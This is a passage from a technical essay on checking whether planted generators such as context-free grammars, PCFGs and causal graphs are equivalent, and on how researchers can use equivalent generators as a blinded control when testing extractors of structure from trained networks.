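Most of the six standards require researchers to know whether two generators are equivalent. They can check this for deterministic automata by minimising both and comparing the results, and for causal graphs without hidden variables by comparing the adjacencies and the unshielded colliders. *On the Computation of Distances for Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (de la Higuera, Scicluna and Nederhof, 2014) notes that hidden Markov models also have an efficient equivalence test.

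Context-free grammars are much harder to compare. Whether two of them generate the same set of strings is undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair. A search through all strings will eventually find a string that only one grammar generates if there is one, but otherwise the search never ends.

Equivalence is decidable, however, for deterministic grammars, roughly those that a parser can process from left to right without guessing. Géraud Sénizergues proved this around 2000. *Why the equivalence problem for unambiguous grammars has not been solved* (2022) explains that most unambiguous grammars, which give each string at most one tree, are not deterministic, and that it was still unknown whether equivalence is decidable for them.

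Two PCFGs are equivalent if every string has the same probability under both. When the probabilities are rational, this reduces to comparing numbers of trees. For example, the doubling grammar has the rules S → S S with probability 1/4 and S → a with probability 3/4. Replacing S → a with three distinguishable copies gives four rules, each with probability 1/4. The string *aa* then has 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 trees, each using three rules, so its probability is still 9 / 4³ = 9/64. Any two PCFGs with rational probabilities can be rewritten this way with a common denominator. Because every tree for a string of n words uses 2n − 1 rules in Chomsky normal form, they are equivalent exactly when every string has the same number of trees in both rewritten versions.

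De la Higuera and colleagues cite a proof that an algorithm for either problem would also solve the other, and they call the counting problem a long-standing open question. Balaji, Clemente and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplicity Problems on Algebraic Series and Context-Free Grammars*, improved the bounds on the counting problem's difficulty in special cases. These include grammars with a one-letter alphabet and grammars for bounded languages, whose strings consist of repeated blocks in a fixed order, such as some *a*'s followed by some *b*'s. The general problem seems to have no published solution as of early December 2026.

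Measuring how far apart two PCFGs are is harder still. One natural distance adds up the absolute differences in probability over all strings. It equals 2 exactly when the grammars share no strings, which is undecidable, so no algorithm can compute this distance for every pair. De la Higuera and colleagues prove similar results for several other measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Researchers can still estimate the divergence from samples, but they can't tell from an estimate near zero whether the grammars are equivalent or only very similar.

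### Tools that work in practice

Undecidability rules out a method that always works, but many particular pairs of grammars are easy. Schmellenkamp, Zeume and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and explaining (in)equivalence of context-free grammars*, built a program to mark students' homework, which must decide whether a student's grammar generates the same strings as the teacher's. It combines four methods:

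- It searches for a string that only one of the grammars generates.
- It puts each grammar into a standard form that doesn't depend on the names of hidden symbols or the order of the rules.
- It rewrites grammars with transformations that preserve the set of strings.
- It applies a complete decision procedure if one of the languages is bounded.

Of 55,662 student attempts, 10,204 were correct and 45,458 were incorrect. The program proved 8,998 of the correct grammars equivalent to the solution and proved all but 7 of the incorrect ones wrong. Homework grammars are small, and the program ignores probabilities, but a testbed could use the same combination as a first check.

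Another partial method compares all strings of one length at once. *Cocke–Younger–Kasami–Schwartz–Zippel algorithm and relatives* (2022) introduces an efficient algorithm for unambiguous grammars, named after a standard parsing algorithm and a standard way to compare polynomials by plugging in random numbers. The same idea extends to PCFGs by giving each word a random number at each position, multiplying the numbers along each string, and averaging the products weighted by string probability.

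For example, let *a* and *b* be worth 2 and 3 in the first position, and 5 and 7 in the second. A grammar that produces *ab* and *ba* equally often has a total of ½(2 × 7) + ½(3 × 5) = 14.5. One that produces *aa* and *bb* equally often has a total of ½(2 × 5) + ½(3 × 7) = 15.5, so the grammars differ. A parsing table computes these totals without listing the strings, whose number grows exponentially with length. If the totals agree for numbers drawn from a large range, the grammars almost certainly agree on every string of that length.

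Two grammars with unlimited recursion can agree on every string up to some length and still differ on longer ones. But the layered grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li have no recursion, and their strings have at most 729 words. Researchers could test whether two such grammars are equivalent by comparing them at every length from 64 to 729, with a negligible chance of error. The general undecidability result therefore doesn't justify leaving equivalence unchecked in testbeds of this kind.

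Experimenters can also build an equivalent generator instead of searching for one. They can split a three-part rule in either direction, reverse a causal arrow and recalculate the tables, or change the basis of a hidden Markov model. Each change provably preserves the distribution.

### A control with equivalent generators

An extractor that sees only the trained network should behave the same way whichever equivalent generator the experimenters plant. Researchers can test this with a control experiment:

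1. Build at least one generator equivalent to the planted one, with probabilities recalculated so that the distributions match exactly.
2. Sample separate corpora of the same size from each generator, and train the same number of networks on each, with settings fixed in advance.
3. Run the extractor without telling it, or whoever operates it, which generator produced which network.
4. Compare how often each output occurs for each generator.

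Suppose researchers train 50 networks on data from X → Y → Z and 50 on data from X ← Y ← Z. If the extractor returns X → Y → Z for 30 of the first 50 and 28 of the second, the difference is well within chance, and the extractor is returning that chain at about the same rate whichever chain generated the data. If the counts are 45 and 10, information other than the shared distribution must have reached the extractor.

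A difference in the output could come from the data, such as a depth limit in the sampling program, or from the set-up, such as labels from the planted grammar. To tell which, researchers can use the same corpus for both generators, if both can produce it, and train from the same initial weights. The networks are then identical, so any difference in the output must come from the set-up.

The probabilities must be recalculated because reversing the arrows of a linear chain while keeping its weights and noise usually changes the data. Testing an extractor on both kinds of reversal is useful. If it can tell the planted chain from the reversal with unchanged numbers but not from the one with recalculated numbers, its success depended on how the experimenters chose the numbers.

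The control also needs a generator that isn't equivalent to the chains, such as the collider X → Y ← Z. An extractor that returned the same chain for every network would pass the comparison between equivalent chains, and only its failure on the collider would show that its output doesn't depend on the network.

Small differences take many runs to detect. If an extractor returns a certain graph about 60% of the time, two groups of 50 networks can easily differ by 10 percentage points by chance. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take at least 750 networks per generator. That many runs are feasible for networks as small as Mohammadpour and Franke's, but not for large language models. For larger networks, a partial check that takes less compute is to train a classifier to predict the generator directly from samples of the corpora. If it does better than chance on new samples, the corpora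 contain information about which generator produced them.

The same control can support claims about how a network computes. If an extractor finds the left split of a grammar's rules whichever split the experimenters planted, their choice can't explain the finding. The finding could still come from a bias in the extractor, so researchers would also want to test the extractor on networks built by hand to use each split.

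### What a testbed report should declare

Readers can judge a claim of recovery only if they know what the extractor could have found. Most of this fits in a few lines. For a testbed with a planted chain, the declaration could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Family of generators | Causal graphs over X, Y and Z, with no hidden common causes and no restrictions on the probability tables |
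| Equivalence class | X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z |
| Choice of generator | Graph chosen by hand, tables drawn at random, then recalculated for the two equivalent graphs |
| Information given to the extractor | The trained network and the names of the variables, without labels or interventions |
| Fit of the network | Difference between its average loss and the entropy of the data |
| Standard of recovery | The whole class, X — Y — Z, fixed before training |
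| Highest possible score on the planted graph | 1/3 on average if the experimenters plant all three graphs equally often |
| Control | Rates of each output for the three equivalent graphs and for the collider |

How well the network fits the data matters because a poorly trained network may lack even the features that the data determine. A description of how the generator was chosen should include any filtering, because filtering changes which generators the result applies to. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced grammars whose sample strings had several parses.

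Researchers who plant a grammar often cannot list its whole equivalence class. They can still name the equivalents they know of, state whether a proof or a comparison of strings up to some length supports each one, and say that there may be others. If they restrict the family of grammars to make the answer unique, as Allen-Zhu and Li do by arranging symbols in levels, they should declare the restriction too, because the extractor's success depends on it as much as on the network.
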